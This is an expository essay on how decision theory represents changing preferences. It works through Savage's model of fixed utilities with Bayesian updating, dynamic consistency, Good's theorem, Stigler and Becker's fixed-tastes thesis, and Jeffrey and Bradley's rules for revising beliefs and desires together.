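# Representing changing preferences with expected utility, and how this compares with preferences over preferences

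## Preference, expected utility and the ways a preference can change

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's beliefs, desires and choices should fit together. Its orthodox core is expected utility theory, a rule for choosing under uncertainty. The agent weights the value of each possible outcome of an option by its probability, adds these up, and prefers the option with the greatest sum. Strohmaier and Messerli point out in *Preference Change* (2023) that for most of the field's history, theorists worked with an agent whose preferences stay the same. But people learn facts, lose their taste for things they used to love, think of possibilities they had never considered, and sometimes realize only late what they wanted all along. Some also have preferences about their own preferences, and would like to want something else.

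Some theorists represent changing preferences within expected utility theory, while others give the agent preferences about which preferences to have. Both approaches start from the same notion of preference.

### Preference relations

A preference compares two options from one agent's point of view. A ≽ B means that she ranks A at least as high as B. She strictly prefers A if A ≽ B but not B ≽ A, and she is indifferent if both hold. The relation ≽ is complete if, for any two options A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A. It is transitive if A ≽ C whenever A ≽ B and B ≽ C. A complete and transitive relation on a finite set ranks all the options in a single order, possibly with ties. An ordinal utility function represents this order by assigning higher numbers to preferred options and equal numbers to tied ones.

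Philosophers dispute both conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* casts doubt on completeness, which would require an agent to be able to compare, for example, two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Many decision theorists follow the philosopher Richard Jeffrey in requiring only that an agent could fill any gaps in her preferences without breaking the other conditions.

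The best-known defence of transitivity is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. If she starts with A, then after three swaps she owns A again and is thirty cents poorer. The argument has some force, but it assumes that she would pay for each swap regardless of the earlier ones, which a critic can deny. Some cases also count against transitivity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. A drinker who cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups may be indifferent between every adjacent pair and still clearly prefer the first cup to the last.

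### From lotteries to utility

Ordinal utilities are not enough for choices under uncertainty, because they give the order of the options but not the distances between them. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. To find where Bangkok falls between the other two, we can offer her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and raise the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent between the lottery and Bangkok. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, and we set Amsterdam's utility at 0 and Cardiff's at 1, then Bangkok's utility is 0.75.

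This procedure presupposes that she values a lottery at its expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, showed in 1944 what her preferences must be like for that to hold. They considered all lotteries over a finite set of outcomes, including lotteries whose prizes are further lotteries, and imposed three conditions:

- Ordering: her preferences over lotteries are complete and transitive.
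- Continuity: if she ranks B between A and C, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: if she mixes A and B with the same third prize C, at the same odds, the two mixtures stand in the same order as A and B did.

They proved that her preferences meet these conditions if and only if there is a utility function u on outcomes such that she ranks lotteries by expected utility, the sum of each prize's utility times its probability.

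The function u is unique only up to scale and zero point. Suppose one lottery gives Cardiff or Amsterdam at even odds, and another gives Bangkok with probability 0.8 and Amsterdam with probability 0.2. On the scale above, their expected utilities are 0.5 and 0.6, so she prefers the second. Multiplying every utility by 4 and adding 1 gives Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff utilities of 1, 4 and 5. The lotteries then come to 3 and 3.4, and their order is unchanged because the probabilities in each lottery sum to one, so the expected utilities are stretched and shifted in the same way. Squaring the original utilities instead gives 0, 0.5625 and 1, which keeps the cities in order but reverses the ranking of the lotteries, which now come to 0.5 and 0.45. Stretching by a positive factor and shifting therefore preserve the ranking of lotteries, while any other transformation distorts the relative distances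 between utilities that the lotteries were used to measure.

Two people's utilities have no common unit or zero, and neither do one person's utilities in March and in May. If Bangkok has utility 4 for her in March and 8 in May, that alone does not show that she likes Bangkok any better in May. Comparing the two numbers requires a further assumption about how the scales are related.

Continuity and independence have their critics too. Against continuity, many people deny that they would accept any chance of death, however small, for ten dollars. The usual reply is that people do cross the street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which carries a small risk of death. The economist Maurice Allais raised the best-known objection to independence in 1953. In a version with 100 tickets, many people prefer $2,400 for sure to a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. The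 same people prefer a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets to one that pays $2,400 on 34, where all other tickets pay nothing. The two pairs differ only in what 66 of the tickets pay, and within each pair those tickets pay the same under both options. No utility function fits both choices, because the first requires 0.34 times the utility of $2,400 to be greater than 0.33 times the utility of $2,500 plus 0.01 times the utility of nothing, and the second requires it to be less.

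### Savage's states, outcomes and acts

Lotteries come with their probabilities printed on them, and most choices do not. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) the statistician Leonard Savage described options in a way that leaves the probabilities out. A state is a way the world might be that the agent does not control. An outcome is what she ends up with and cares about. An act assigns an outcome to every state, so that each row of the following table is an act:

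| | No rain | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Walk without umbrella | very comfortable stroll | miserable wet stroll |
| Walk with umbrella | comfortable stroll | comfortable stroll |

Suppose a stroll without the umbrella is worth 10 to her if it stays dry and 0 if it rains, a stroll with the umbrella is worth 6 either way, and she gives rain probability p. Walking without the umbrella then has expected utility 10 × (1 − p) and walking with it has 6, so she should take the umbrella when p is above 0.4.

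Savage derived these numbers from her ranking of acts rather than assuming them. The ranking has to cover every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including one that yields a miserable wet stroll even when the sun is out. Her beliefs can be inferred from this ranking. For example, if she would rather have a prize if it rains than the same prize if it stays dry, she thinks rain more likely than not. Savage's conditions justify this kind of inference. Besides ordering, they include the sure-thing principle (states in which two acts have the same outcome make no difference to how she ranks the acts), the condition that she ranks outcomes the same way whichever state obtains, and the condition that the size of the prize does not affect which event she would rather bet on. She must also prefer some outcome to another, and the states must divide finely enough.

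If her ranking meets all of these conditions, there is exactly one probability function, and one utility function up to the choice of scale and zero point, whose expected utilities reproduce it. Probability and utility are derived from preference in the sense that they summarize her ranking, which she can have without computing anything.

Savage's derivation gives a unique probability function only because he measures utility on a scale that stays the same from state to state, and choices alone do not show that this is the right scale. For example, a walker who gives rain a probability of 1/2 ranks all acts the same way as one who gives it 1/3 but for whom every outcome counts double when it rains, because the doubled value exactly offsets the lower probability. Another worry is that someone indifferent between all outcomes would have no preferences from which to infer her beliefs, though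 she could surely still think that rain was likely.

### Four sources of change

We can use a probability function and a utility function to identify where a change of preference comes from. The simplest source is new information. In an example from the older text of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, someone buys a brand of fluoride toothpaste because she believes that fluoride prevents cavities. When she stops believing this, she no longer prefers that brand. Her probabilities have changed, but she still ultimately wants healthy teeth.

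A change of taste is a change in the utilities of fully described outcomes. When Shakespeare's Benedick remarks that a man "loves the meat in his youth that he cannot endure in his age", it would be strange to insist that the man has discovered a new fact about meat. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker took a position close to this in 1977, arguing that stable preferences, together with changes in prices and incomes, could explain addiction, habit, advertising and fashion. A theorist can often keep preferences stable by describing outcomes more finely. But Franz Dietrich and Christian List objected, in an argument that Strohmaier and Messerli discuss, that the theorist must then credit the agent with beliefs and preferences about many more things than she plausibly has in mind. This seems right as an objection to using the method everywhere, but it leaves open how many particular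 cases Stigler and Becker got right.

News can also change a person's tastes. A sociable person who learns that someone she loved has died may stop liking parties, even though she has learned nothing new about parties. So knowing that a preference changed after some news is not enough to tell which kind of change it was.

A preference can change when an agent becomes aware of a new possibility. Suppose a tenant prefers the flat above the bar because it is close to everything. Then it occurs to her for the first time that she could work from home, and she now prefers the quiet flat. Before then, she had not assigned working from home any probability, even a low one, and her old table did not include it. Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues, in *Preference Change*, built a formal model for such cases because most models of rational action define every state and action in advance.

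The last source is clarification. A graduate with two job offers cannot say which she prefers. A slightly higher salary at one would not settle the matter, so she does not find them equally good. After a week's thought, she prefers the first. Before then, no single utility function described her preferences. What happened during the week depends on the kind of gap in her preferences. She may already have had a complete ranking and only needed to find it, in which case clarification looks a lot like learning about herself. Or she may have been able to fill the gap in several ways, and formed a preference where she had none.

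### One switch, several explanations

An observer who sees only the choice often cannot tell these changes apart. In June, the walker gives rain a probability of 0.3. Leaving the umbrella at home is worth 7 to her and taking it is worth 6, so she leaves it. In September she takes it. She may have read a forecast that puts rain at 0.5, which lowers the value of going without to 5. Or the probability may still be 0.3, but she no longer minds the umbrella's weight, so the stroll with it is now worth 8. Or she may have realized that rain could ruin the phone in her pocket. If a soaking with a ruined phone is worth −10, the value of going without drops to 4. Or she may have left the umbrella behind in June out of habit, without having decided how much its weight bothered her, and since decided that it hardly does.

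Seeing more of her choices would narrow down which case applies. If she also bets on the weather, her bets should change in the first case and stay the same in the others. But this test relies on Savage's assumption that a prize is worth the same to her in rain and in sunshine.

Whether a preference has changed also depends on how the observer describes the outcomes. The lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* give the example of Emily, who is undecided between a red mug and a blue one, buys the red one more or less arbitrarily, and then turns down an offer of £1 to swap it for the blue one. If utility attaches to mugs, her preferences seem to have changed when she bought the red one. But her choices also fit a description in which utility attaches to everything she cares about, she dislikes giving up what she owns, and only her situation changed.

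### Wanting to want something else

A smoker lights a cigarette and wishes that she did not want it. She prefers smoking to not smoking, but she would prefer to have the opposite preference. The latter is a second-order preference because its objects are themselves preferences. Jeffrey discussed the topic in "Preference among Preferences" (*The Journal of Philosophy*, 1974). The economist Jun Hyun Ji gives the idea a behavioural reading in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing* (2025), where to prefer a preference is to prefer behaving as if one held it.

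Her wish differs from the four kinds of preference change because she has both of her preferences at once and may keep them for forty years, whereas a change is a difference between what an agent prefers at one time and at another. She knows the health risks, has not become aware of any new possibility, and has no doubt that she wants the cigarette. The wish also differs from a forecast. She might expect her craving to fade and be sorry about it, or want it to fade and expect that it never will. Her wish can still concern a change, as when she enrols in a course because she hopes it will change her tastes.

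### What a representation has to settle

It is almost too easy to represent an agent with changing preferences as an expected-utility maximizer. If her preferences meet Savage's conditions on Monday, his theorem gives a probability function and a utility function for that day. If they meet the conditions again on Friday, it gives another pair, but nothing in the theorem connects the two pairs, however much her preferences have changed. A construction has content only if it connects them, and theorists do this by holding something fixed. Savage's own treatment of learning keeps the utilities fixed and changes the probabilities, with conditions on what she would prefer if she learned that an event had occurred. Jeffrey assigned desirability to propositions, so that a change in her beliefs can also change her desires. Others fix a larger set of possibilities, or a utility function over the agent's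 own future tastes. To compare these constructions, one has to ask what each holds fixed, what it lets vary, and which conditions on her preferences guarantee that the representation exists.

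## Savage's model of fixed tastes and updated probabilities

The simplest of these constructions is Savage's, in which new information changes an agent's ranking of acts only by changing her probabilities.

Suppose a patient has to choose between two treatments. Treatment A is worth 10 to her if she has a certain condition and 0 if she does not, while treatment B is worth 6 either way. She gives the condition a probability of 0.5, so A has expected utility 5 and she prefers B. She can also take a test that is right 80% of the time, whether or not she has the condition. That makes four states, with these probabilities:

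| | Positive test | Negative test |
|---|---|---|
| Condition present | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Condition absent | 0.1 | 0.4 |

A positive result occurs in two states, with probabilities 0.4 and 0.1, so its total probability is 0.5. After a positive result, the condition has probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. A is now worth 8, and she should prefer it to B. This is Bayesian updating. When she learns that an event E occurred, her new probability for any event F is P(F|E), the old probability of F and E together divided by the old probability of E. Decision theorists have derived this rule from constraints on her preferences.

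### Preference given an event

In *The Sure-Thing Principle*, Baccelli and Hartmann (2023) trace the derivation back to Savage's story of a businessman who considers buying a property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would win, so he decides to buy without knowing which. Savage called this reasoning the sure-thing principle and thought hardly any other principle of decision was so readily acceptable. But he did not make it an axiom in this form, because it refers to what the businessman knows, and his theory had no terms for knowledge. Instead, he looked for conditions on the ranking of acts that would capture the same idea.

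An event E is a set of states. Let fEh be the act that yields what f yields if E occurs and what h yields if it does not. The agent prefers f to g given E if she prefers fEh to gEh. These two acts have the same outcomes outside E, so only their outcomes inside E can make her prefer one to the other.

In the patient's case, let f be treatment A, g and h both treatment B, and E a positive result. Then fEh is the plan to take A after a positive result and B after a negative one, and gEh is B whatever the result. The plan is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.5 × 6 = 7, and B is worth 6. She therefore prefers A to B given a positive result, even though she prefers B to A overall.

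This definition works only if the choice of h does not matter, and for some people it does. Hill (2020) discusses an investor who faces a version of Daniel Ellsberg's urn, in which a third of the balls are red and the rest are green or blue in unknown proportion. Many people would rather win $10 million on red than on green, because they know the chance of red. But if blue also pays $10 million in both cases, many of the same people would rather bet on green, because they know the chance of green or blue. Whether they prefer red to green given that the ball is not blue therefore depends on whether h pays nothing or $10 million on blue, so they have no conditional preference in Savage's sense.

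The formal sure-thing principle rules this pattern out. If fEh is at least as good as gEh for one h, it must be at least as good for every h. Baccelli and Hartmann prove that, for complete and transitive preferences, this condition is equivalent to the businessman's case-by-case reasoning. One direction of the proof starts with the plan of not buying, whoever wins. Changing this to "buy only if the Democrat wins" gives a plan that is at least as good, because he prefers buying given that event. Changing that to "buy, whoever wins" again gives a plan at least as good as the previous one, for the same reason. By transitivity, buying is at least as good as not buying.

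If the agent meets all of Savage's conditions, we can write out the expected utility of fEh as a sum over the states in E and a sum over the rest:

EU(fEh) = Σ_{s in E} P(s)u(f(s)) + Σ_{s not in E} P(s)u(h(s))

The second sum is the same for gEh, so it drops out of the comparison. If P(E) is greater than zero, we can divide what remains by P(E) without changing the order. It follows that she prefers f to g given E exactly when

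Σ_{s in E} P(s|E)u(f(s)) > Σ_{s in E} P(s|E)u(g(s)).

Her conditional preferences therefore have an expected-utility representation of their own, with the old utility function u and the new probabilities P(·|E).

The sure-thing principle alone does not keep u fixed. A diner who prefers soup to ice cream on cold days and ice cream to soup on hot ones can satisfy it, because what she would eat on a hot day need not affect what she wants on a cold one. But she violates another of Savage's conditions, which requires her to rank outcomes the same way whichever non-null event occurs. Baccelli and Hartmann note that neither condition implies the other. *On conditioning and consistency for nonlinear functionals* (Berton, Doldi and Maggis, 2024) uses the sure-thing principle to characterize the preferences that remain consistent with one another as information changes, and the corresponding utility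 function may depend on the state. To describe the diner with a fixed utility function, Savage would have to count "soup on a cold day" and "soup on a hot day" as different outcomes.

### From a plan to a preference

All of this concerns how the patient ranks plans before she takes the test. Once she sees a positive result she has a new ranking, and so far nothing guarantees that it matches the conditional preferences she had beforehand. Three conditions close the gap:

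- Dynamic consistency: after learning E, she prefers f to g if and only if she preferred the plan fEg to g beforehand.
- Consequentialism: after learning E, she is indifferent between any two acts that have the same outcomes throughout E. What an act would have yielded had E not occurred no longer matters to her.
- Non-nullness: E made some difference to her ranking of acts before she learned it.

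*Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2021) distinguishes two requirements within dynamic consistency. The forward-looking requirement is that an agent carries out the plan she originally preferred. The backward-looking requirement is that if she prefers act f after learning event E, she would have been willing to commit in advance to f for that case. Savage took something like consequentialism for granted. *Generalized Subjective Lexicographic Expected Utility Representation* (Cruz Sanchez, 2016) quotes his remark that, on any reasonable interpretation, a preference given an event should not depend on what the acts yield outside it.

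To see how the conditions combine, suppose she preferred fEh to gEh before learning E. These acts differ only inside E, so by dynamic consistency she prefers f to gEh afterwards. By consequentialism she is then indifferent between gEh and g, because they agree inside E. So she prefers f to g, as Savage's definition implies, and the calculation above shows that her new ranking has the utility function u and the probabilities P(·|E). E must be non-null because if P(E) is zero, she is always indifferent between fEh and gEh, and calculating P(·|E) would require dividing by zero. *Inertial Updating* (2023) says a major drawback of the standard model is that it doesn't restrict beliefs after null events.

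Ghirardato (2002), in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, derived expected utility and Bayesian updating together from conditions on an agent's rankings before and after she learns something. Theorists had long relied on the connection between dynamic consistency and Bayesian updating, but nobody had explicitly proved it in a setting where all probabilities come from the agent's preferences. The result, as Kovach (2021) states it in *Conservative Updating*, is that if the agent's ranking has an expected-utility form after every event, dynamic consistency and consequentialism are necessary and sufficient for Bayesian updating.

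Epstein and Le Breton (1993), in *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs must be Bayesian*, had already reached a similar conclusion without assuming the sure-thing principle. They kept Savage's other axioms, added dynamic consistency, and showed that the agent must still update by Bayes's rule. Someone who finds the sure-thing principle too strong, but accepts the other axioms and thinks that rational people stick to their plans, is therefore still committed to Bayesian beliefs. Conversely, Siniscalchi (2011) explains that an expected-utility maximizer who updates by Bayes's rule is dynamically consistent as long as her attitudes to risk do not change.

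The patient does worse by her own standards if she is dynamically inconsistent. Suppose she knows that she will lose her nerve after a positive result and take B instead of switching to A as planned. She then expects to get 6, while the plan is worth 7 to her now, so she would give up anything worth less than 1 to bind herself to it. Someone who foresees a change in her tastes may also want to bind herself, but this patient's tastes are fixed, and she is simply failing to use the test.

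### People who do not update this way

Kovach describes someone who favours coal but concedes that alternative energy would be better if climate change is occurring. She then learns of the scientific consensus that climate change is occurring. A dynamically consistent agent would now favour alternative energy, but many people move only partway towards what new evidence supports. Kovach models this by mixing the old probabilities with the updated ones. If the patient puts a weight of 0.7 on her old probability of 0.5 and 0.3 on the updated 0.8, she gives the condition a probability of 0.59 after a positive result. A is then worth only 5.9 to her, so she keeps B, contrary to the plan she preferred. She also violates consequentialism, because the old probabilities still give some weight to states in which the test came out negative.

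Kovach's axiom allows such lapses only when the information conflicts with the agent's initial preference. If someone initially prefers alternative energy to coal, and also prefers it on the assumption that climate change is occurring, the axiom rules out switching to coal when they learn that climate change is occurring. If an agent's ranking has an expected-utility form at each event, the axiom holds exactly when the agent's beliefs are mixtures of the old and the updated probabilities.

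It is hard to tell from someone's final belief alone whether she has violated Bayes's rule. A patient who ends up at 0.59 may be a Bayesian who thinks the test is right only 59% of the time. Asking about plans before the test distinguishes this sceptic from the slow updater. The sceptic values the plan of switching to A after a positive result at 0.5 × 5.9 + 0.5 × 6 = 5.95, so she prefers B from the start, while the slow updater initially prefers the plan of switching. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) proves a general version of this result. If an agent has expected-utility preferences and her utility function doesn't change, she is dynamically consistent if and only if there is some view of how the signals arise on which she is a Bayesian. That view may be mistaken, but her rankings determine it uniquely.

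People who avoid unknown chances in Ellsberg's urn are in a more difficult position. Suppose they learn that the ball is not blue. If they disregard what blue would have paid, they now have only one ranking of the bets on red and green, which must conflict with one of their two earlier preferences. Galanis (2019), in *Dynamic Consistency, Valuable Information and Subjective Beliefs*, states more generally that preferences sensitive to unknown chances must fail either dynamic consistency or consequentialism.

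Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, tested which of the two conditions people give up. Subjects chose in a variant of the three-colour urn before and after receiving a signal. Most subjects who were neutral towards unknown chances satisfied both conditions and behaved like Bayesian expected-utility maximizers. Most of those who disliked unknown chances violated at least one, and they were more likely to satisfy consequentialism than dynamic consistency. Hill argues that the dilemma is not real, because the standard formulation of dynamic consistency is mistaken and a better one removes the conflict. But even on his view, Savage's definition of conditional preference does not cover people who dislike unknown chances, because their answers depend on h.

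The economist Massimiliano Amarante found a further limit, which Cruz Sanchez summarizes. An agent's conditional preferences can each have an expected-utility form even when her unconditional preference has none. For example, suppose the patient is sure that the condition has probability 0.8 given a positive result and 0.2 given a negative one, but has no settled view of how likely a positive result is. She considers every probability from 0.4 to 0.6 and judges each treatment by its lowest expected value across that range. A is worth 8 after a positive result and 2 after a negative one, so its lowest value is 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4. Another treatment, C, is worth 10 if she does not have the condition and 0 if she does. It is therefore worth 2 after a positive result and 8 after a negative one, and its lowest value is also 4.4.

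She is therefore indifferent between A and C, and prefers a treatment worth 5 for sure to both. No probability for the condition fits these preferences on her utility scale, because indifference between A and C would require a probability of 0.5, and at 0.5 both would be worth 5. Yet she maximizes expected utility after either test result. She also carries out her plans, because a change that improves a plan after one result and leaves it the same after the other improves it at every probability she considers. This does not contradict Ghirardato's theorem, which derives expected utility from conditions on an agent's rankings. Her ranking before the test has no expected-utility form, so she must violate at least one of those conditions. For example, dynamic consistency holds for the two test results but need not hold for other events she might learn. Amarante's result does mean that someone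 can behave like an expected-utility maximizer after every possible test result without having been one before the test.

### The averaging condition

If the patient satisfies Savage's conditions and updates by Bayes's rule, her present and future valuations of a treatment have a simple relationship. Before the test, A is worth 5 to her. Afterwards it will be worth 8 if the result is positive and 2 if it is negative, and she gives each result a probability of 0.5:

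5 = 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2

This is the averaging condition: an option's utility today equals the average of the utilities that the agent expects it to have for her later. It holds for any act f and any set of events E₁, …, Eₙ exactly one of which she will learn:

EU(f) = P(E₁)EU(f|E₁) + … + P(Eₙ)EU(f|Eₙ)

The proof only regroups the terms of a sum. Each state's contribution to EU(f) is its probability times the utility of f's outcome in that state. Conditioning on an event Eᵢ divides the probabilities of the states in Eᵢ by P(Eᵢ), and the average multiplies them by the weight P(Eᵢ), so the two factors cancel.

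So a Bayesian with fixed tastes can expect her valuation of an act to change, but not to rise or fall on average. If the patient were certain that the test would raise her valuation of A to 8, she would already value it at 8. Today's and tomorrow's utilities must be measured on the same scale, which Savage's model guarantees because the utility function stays the same. The average must also use her own probabilities for what she might learn. An outsider who does not know how likely she thought a positive result was can only check that her earlier valuation lies between the later ones. A present value of 3 would also fit later values of 8 and 2 if she had given a positive result only a 1/6 chance.

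### Good's theorem

The averaging condition applies to each act separately, but not to the best available act, because the patient can choose a different treatment after each result. If she has to choose now, her best choice is B, worth 6. If she can wait for the test, she will take A after a positive result and B after a negative one, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 6 = 7, so the test is worth 1 to her.

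The statistician I. J. Good gave the general argument in 1967. Whatever option the agent would choose without the information, she can still choose it after receiving the information, whatever it turns out to be. In each case the best option is at least as good as that one, so the average of the best values is at least as high:

max over options a of Σᵢ P(Eᵢ)EU(a|Eᵢ) ≤ Σᵢ P(Eᵢ) × (max over options a of EU(a|Eᵢ))

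She chooses one option for all cases on the left, and chooses separately in each case on the right. Free information therefore cannot lower her expected utility, and raises it only if some result would lead her to a better choice than she would otherwise have made. A perfect test would raise it to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8. In this example, a test is useful only if it is right more than 60% of the time. If it were right 55% of the time, even a positive result would leave A's expected utility at 5.5, below B's 6, so she would choose B whatever the result.

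The theorem assumes that the information is free, that waiting does not remove any options or change their outcomes, and that the patient will update by Bayes's rule and choose by her present utilities. If she will not update and choose this way, free information can lower her expected utility. Suppose she knows that the test is right 55% of the time but that she will treat a positive result as if the test were right 80% of the time. After a positive result she will take A, which is worth 5.5 in that case by her present probabilities and utilities. Her expected utility with the test is 0.5 × 5.5 + 0.5 × 6 = 5.75, which is less than the 6 she gets by taking B without it, so she has a good reason to refuse the test.

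### Stigler and Becker's thesis

So far, the patient's preferences have changed because of new information. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), Stigler and Becker proposed that economists assume a model with fixed tastes can explain all the preference changes we see in ordinary life. *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (2008) states this thesis as the claim that choices maximize expected utility relative to fixed and universal tastes.

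Stigler and Becker relied mainly on a distinction between the goods people buy and the things they ultimately want. On their account, a household uses goods, time and skills to produce what it wants, such as health, prestige or musical enjoyment. Its tastes for these things stay the same, but the cost of producing them changes.

Stigler and Becker explained acquired tastes in music without assuming that the underlying tastes change. They argued that listening to music builds up a stock of skill and experience, which they treated as a kind of capital, and that a person with more of it gets more appreciation out of an hour of music. Suppose a unit of appreciation is always worth 1 to someone and an hour of cards is always worth 4. At twenty, she gets 2 units of appreciation from an hour of opera, so she plays cards. By forty she gets 6, so she goes to the opera. Her choice has changed because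 a unit of appreciation now takes her ten minutes instead of half an hour, while its value to her has stayed the same. This explanation does not require her to have learned any new fact about opera.

They explained heroin addiction using the same model with the sign reversed. Past use of heroin means the addict needs more of it to produce the same euphoria. If a unit of euphoria takes one dose at first and two doses later, and she cuts back from ten units to eight, her use still rises from ten doses to sixteen. They treated fashion as a way of producing social distinction. A person who replaces a jacket that everyone now wears may still have the same desire to stand out in the right way.

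Critics worry that these explanations, though ingenious, are too easy to construct. The person consumes more of the good in both examples, even though the cost of what she wants falls in the music example and rises in the heroin example. If theorists may decide after seeing the behaviour whether the cost rose or fell, and how strongly the agent responds to it, they can fit a fixed taste to any pattern of use. A cruder way to keep tastes fixed is to include the date in the description of each outcome. We can then assign any utilities we like to "meat at twenty" and "meat at seventy" without saying that Benedick's tastes have changed.

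Zambrano shows in *Testable implications of subjective expected utility theory* that the predictions of expected-utility maximization depend on what the analyst knows about the agent's decision problem. An analyst who observes only the agent's actions, and knows nothing about her payoffs or beliefs, can fit any sequence of actions by choosing suitable payoffs and beliefs. So being able to explain her actions with fixed tastes is not evidence that her tastes are fixed.

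The objection does not defeat every explanation that Stigler and Becker gave, because some can be tested against evidence other than the choices they are meant to explain. If listening builds musical skill, experienced listeners should be better at recognizing themes or following a fugue. If past heroin use makes euphoria more expensive, the same dose should have a weaker effect on regular users, which it does. But heroin also acts on the brain, so it may change what the user wants too, and tolerance alone does not rule this out. For fashion, it is harder to see how distinction could be measured independently.

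A theorist who attributes a change to information has less freedom, because the averaging condition applies. Suppose a student values a ticket for a concert at 2, on a fixed scale, and is certain that she will value it at 6 after a course in music. If the course only gave her information about the concert, she would already value the ticket at 6. Stigler and Becker could say that the course will give her the skill to get more out of the concert, so a ticket with the course and a ticket without it lead to different outcomes. That would explain the change with fixed tastes, provided the ticket is worth only 2 to her if she skips the course.

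## Jeffrey and Bradley on revising beliefs and desires together

Savage's theory assigns utilities only to outcomes, so it can represent the value his walker places on a dry stroll, but not her desire for the rain to stop. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), Jeffrey assigned both probability and desirability to propositions, which can describe the weather, an outcome or the agent's own action.

### Desirability as an average

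Suppose someone on a beach is deciding whether to swim. She does not know whether the water is warm or cold, and she considers the four cases in this table equally likely. The numbers are the desirabilities of the cases.

| | Warm water | Cold water |
|---|---|---|
| She swims | 10 | −6 |
| She stays ashore | 0 | 0 |

Jeffrey's central axiom covers any two propositions A and B that cannot both be true:

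V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

The desirability of a proposition is therefore the average over the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each way is if the proposition is true. "She swims" has a desirability of (10 − 6)/2 = 2 and "she stays ashore" has 0, so she prefers to swim. "The water is warm" has a desirability of 5 and "the water is cold" has −3. A tautology T, such as "the water is cold or it is not", is true in all four cases and has a desirability of 1.

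In *The kinematics of belief and desire*, Bradley (2007) explains that desirability measures how good it would be to learn that a proposition is true, not how good it would be to make it true. Suppose she usually swims when the water is warm, so that a warm swim and a cold day ashore each have probability 0.4 and the other two cases have probability 0.1 each. "She swims" then has desirability (0.4 × 10 − 0.1 × 6)/0.5 = 6.8, because her swimming is evidence that the water is warm, even though it does not warm the water. Savage would still value the act at 2, since in his theory the probabilities of the states do not depend on what she does. From here on, the four cases are equally likely again, so her swimming is no evidence about the water.

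Bradley defines the conditional desirability of X given A as

V(X|A) = V(A and X) − V(A) + V(T)

Learning A and X together is worth as much as learning A plus learning X once A is known. A picnic in the sun is worth more than the sun and a picnic valued separately, because each improves the other. The term V(T) keeps the value of the tautology the same whatever the agent supposes, since a tautology is never news. Given cold water, swimming is worth −6 + 3 + 1 = −2 to the woman on the beach, and staying ashore is worth 0 + 3 + 1 = 4.

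Bradley supports the definition with a rough money-pump argument, which sets V(T) at 0 and treats desirabilities as fair prices. If an agent would pay more for A and X together than the sum of her prices for A and for X given A, a trader can sell her the pair and buy back the parts for less. Bradley concedes that nobody can actually buy and sell truths. Jeffrey and the philosopher James Joyce instead take the conditional desirability of X given A to be V(A and X). Given the same A, both definitions rank all propositions in the same order, but the difference matters later for an argument about whether desires are beliefs.

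In *Conditional desirability* (1999), Bradley distinguishes an agent's conditional desire, which is part of what she wants now, from the desire she would acquire if she learned that the condition held.

### Certain and uncertain evidence

The simplest of Bradley's three models is classical conditioning. When she becomes certain of A, and A is all she learns, she updates her probabilities by Bayes's rule, as in Savage's model, and her old conditional desirabilities become her new desirabilities:

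V\*(X) = V(X|A)

The star marks her attitudes after the change. If she learns that the water is cold, swimming drops to −2 and staying ashore rises to 4, so her preference reverses. The gap of 6 is the same as in the table, where the values are −6 and 0. Both values are 4 higher because cold water was bad news, 4 below the tautology, and she now measures everything from that lower point.

According to *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, this model holds the agent's fundamental beliefs and desires fixed and explains every change of preference by new information. It therefore suits Stigler and Becker's thesis. Bradley proves that the rule is correct if the agent becomes certain of A and her conditional desirabilities given A stay the same. For those desirabilities to stay the same, her conditional probabilities given A must also stay the same. For example, V(cold) is the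 average of the desirabilities of a cold swim and a cold day ashore, weighted by her probabilities for each given cold water. If those probabilities changed, V(cold) would change, and so would the conditional desirability of swimming.

The condition can fail when the way she learns something affects her separately from what she learns. Bradley's examples are someone who learns what heavy drinking does by drinking heavily, and someone who discovers a poisonous snake in the house by standing on it.

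Often the evidence does not make her certain of anything relevant. Suppose the woman on the beach sees a bather hesitate at the water's edge, and her probability for cold water rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Jeffrey's rule for such cases uses a partition, which is a set of propositions A₁, …, Aₙ exactly one of which is true. Here they are "warm" and "cold". Her probabilities for them change, but her probabilities given each of them do not:

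P\*(X) = Σᵢ P(X|Aᵢ)P\*(Aᵢ)

Bradley adds a rule for desirability:

V\*(X) = Σᵢ V(X and Aᵢ)P\*(Aᵢ|X) − k, where k = Σᵢ V(Aᵢ)P\*(Aᵢ) − V(T)

The number k measures how much better the world looks now than before. On the beach, k is 0.75 × (−3) + 0.25 × 5 − 1 = −2. Subtracting k gives swimming a value of 0.75 × (−6) + 0.25 × 10 + 2 = 0 and staying ashore a value of 0 + 2 = 2. She now stays ashore, as she would at any probability of cold water above 0.625.

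This rule is based on the principle that a change in how likely the members of the partition are should not change how much she prefers one member to another. If a lecturer would much rather teach decision theory than introductory logic, her preference should stay just as strong after a rumour about next year's timetable changes how likely she is to teach each.

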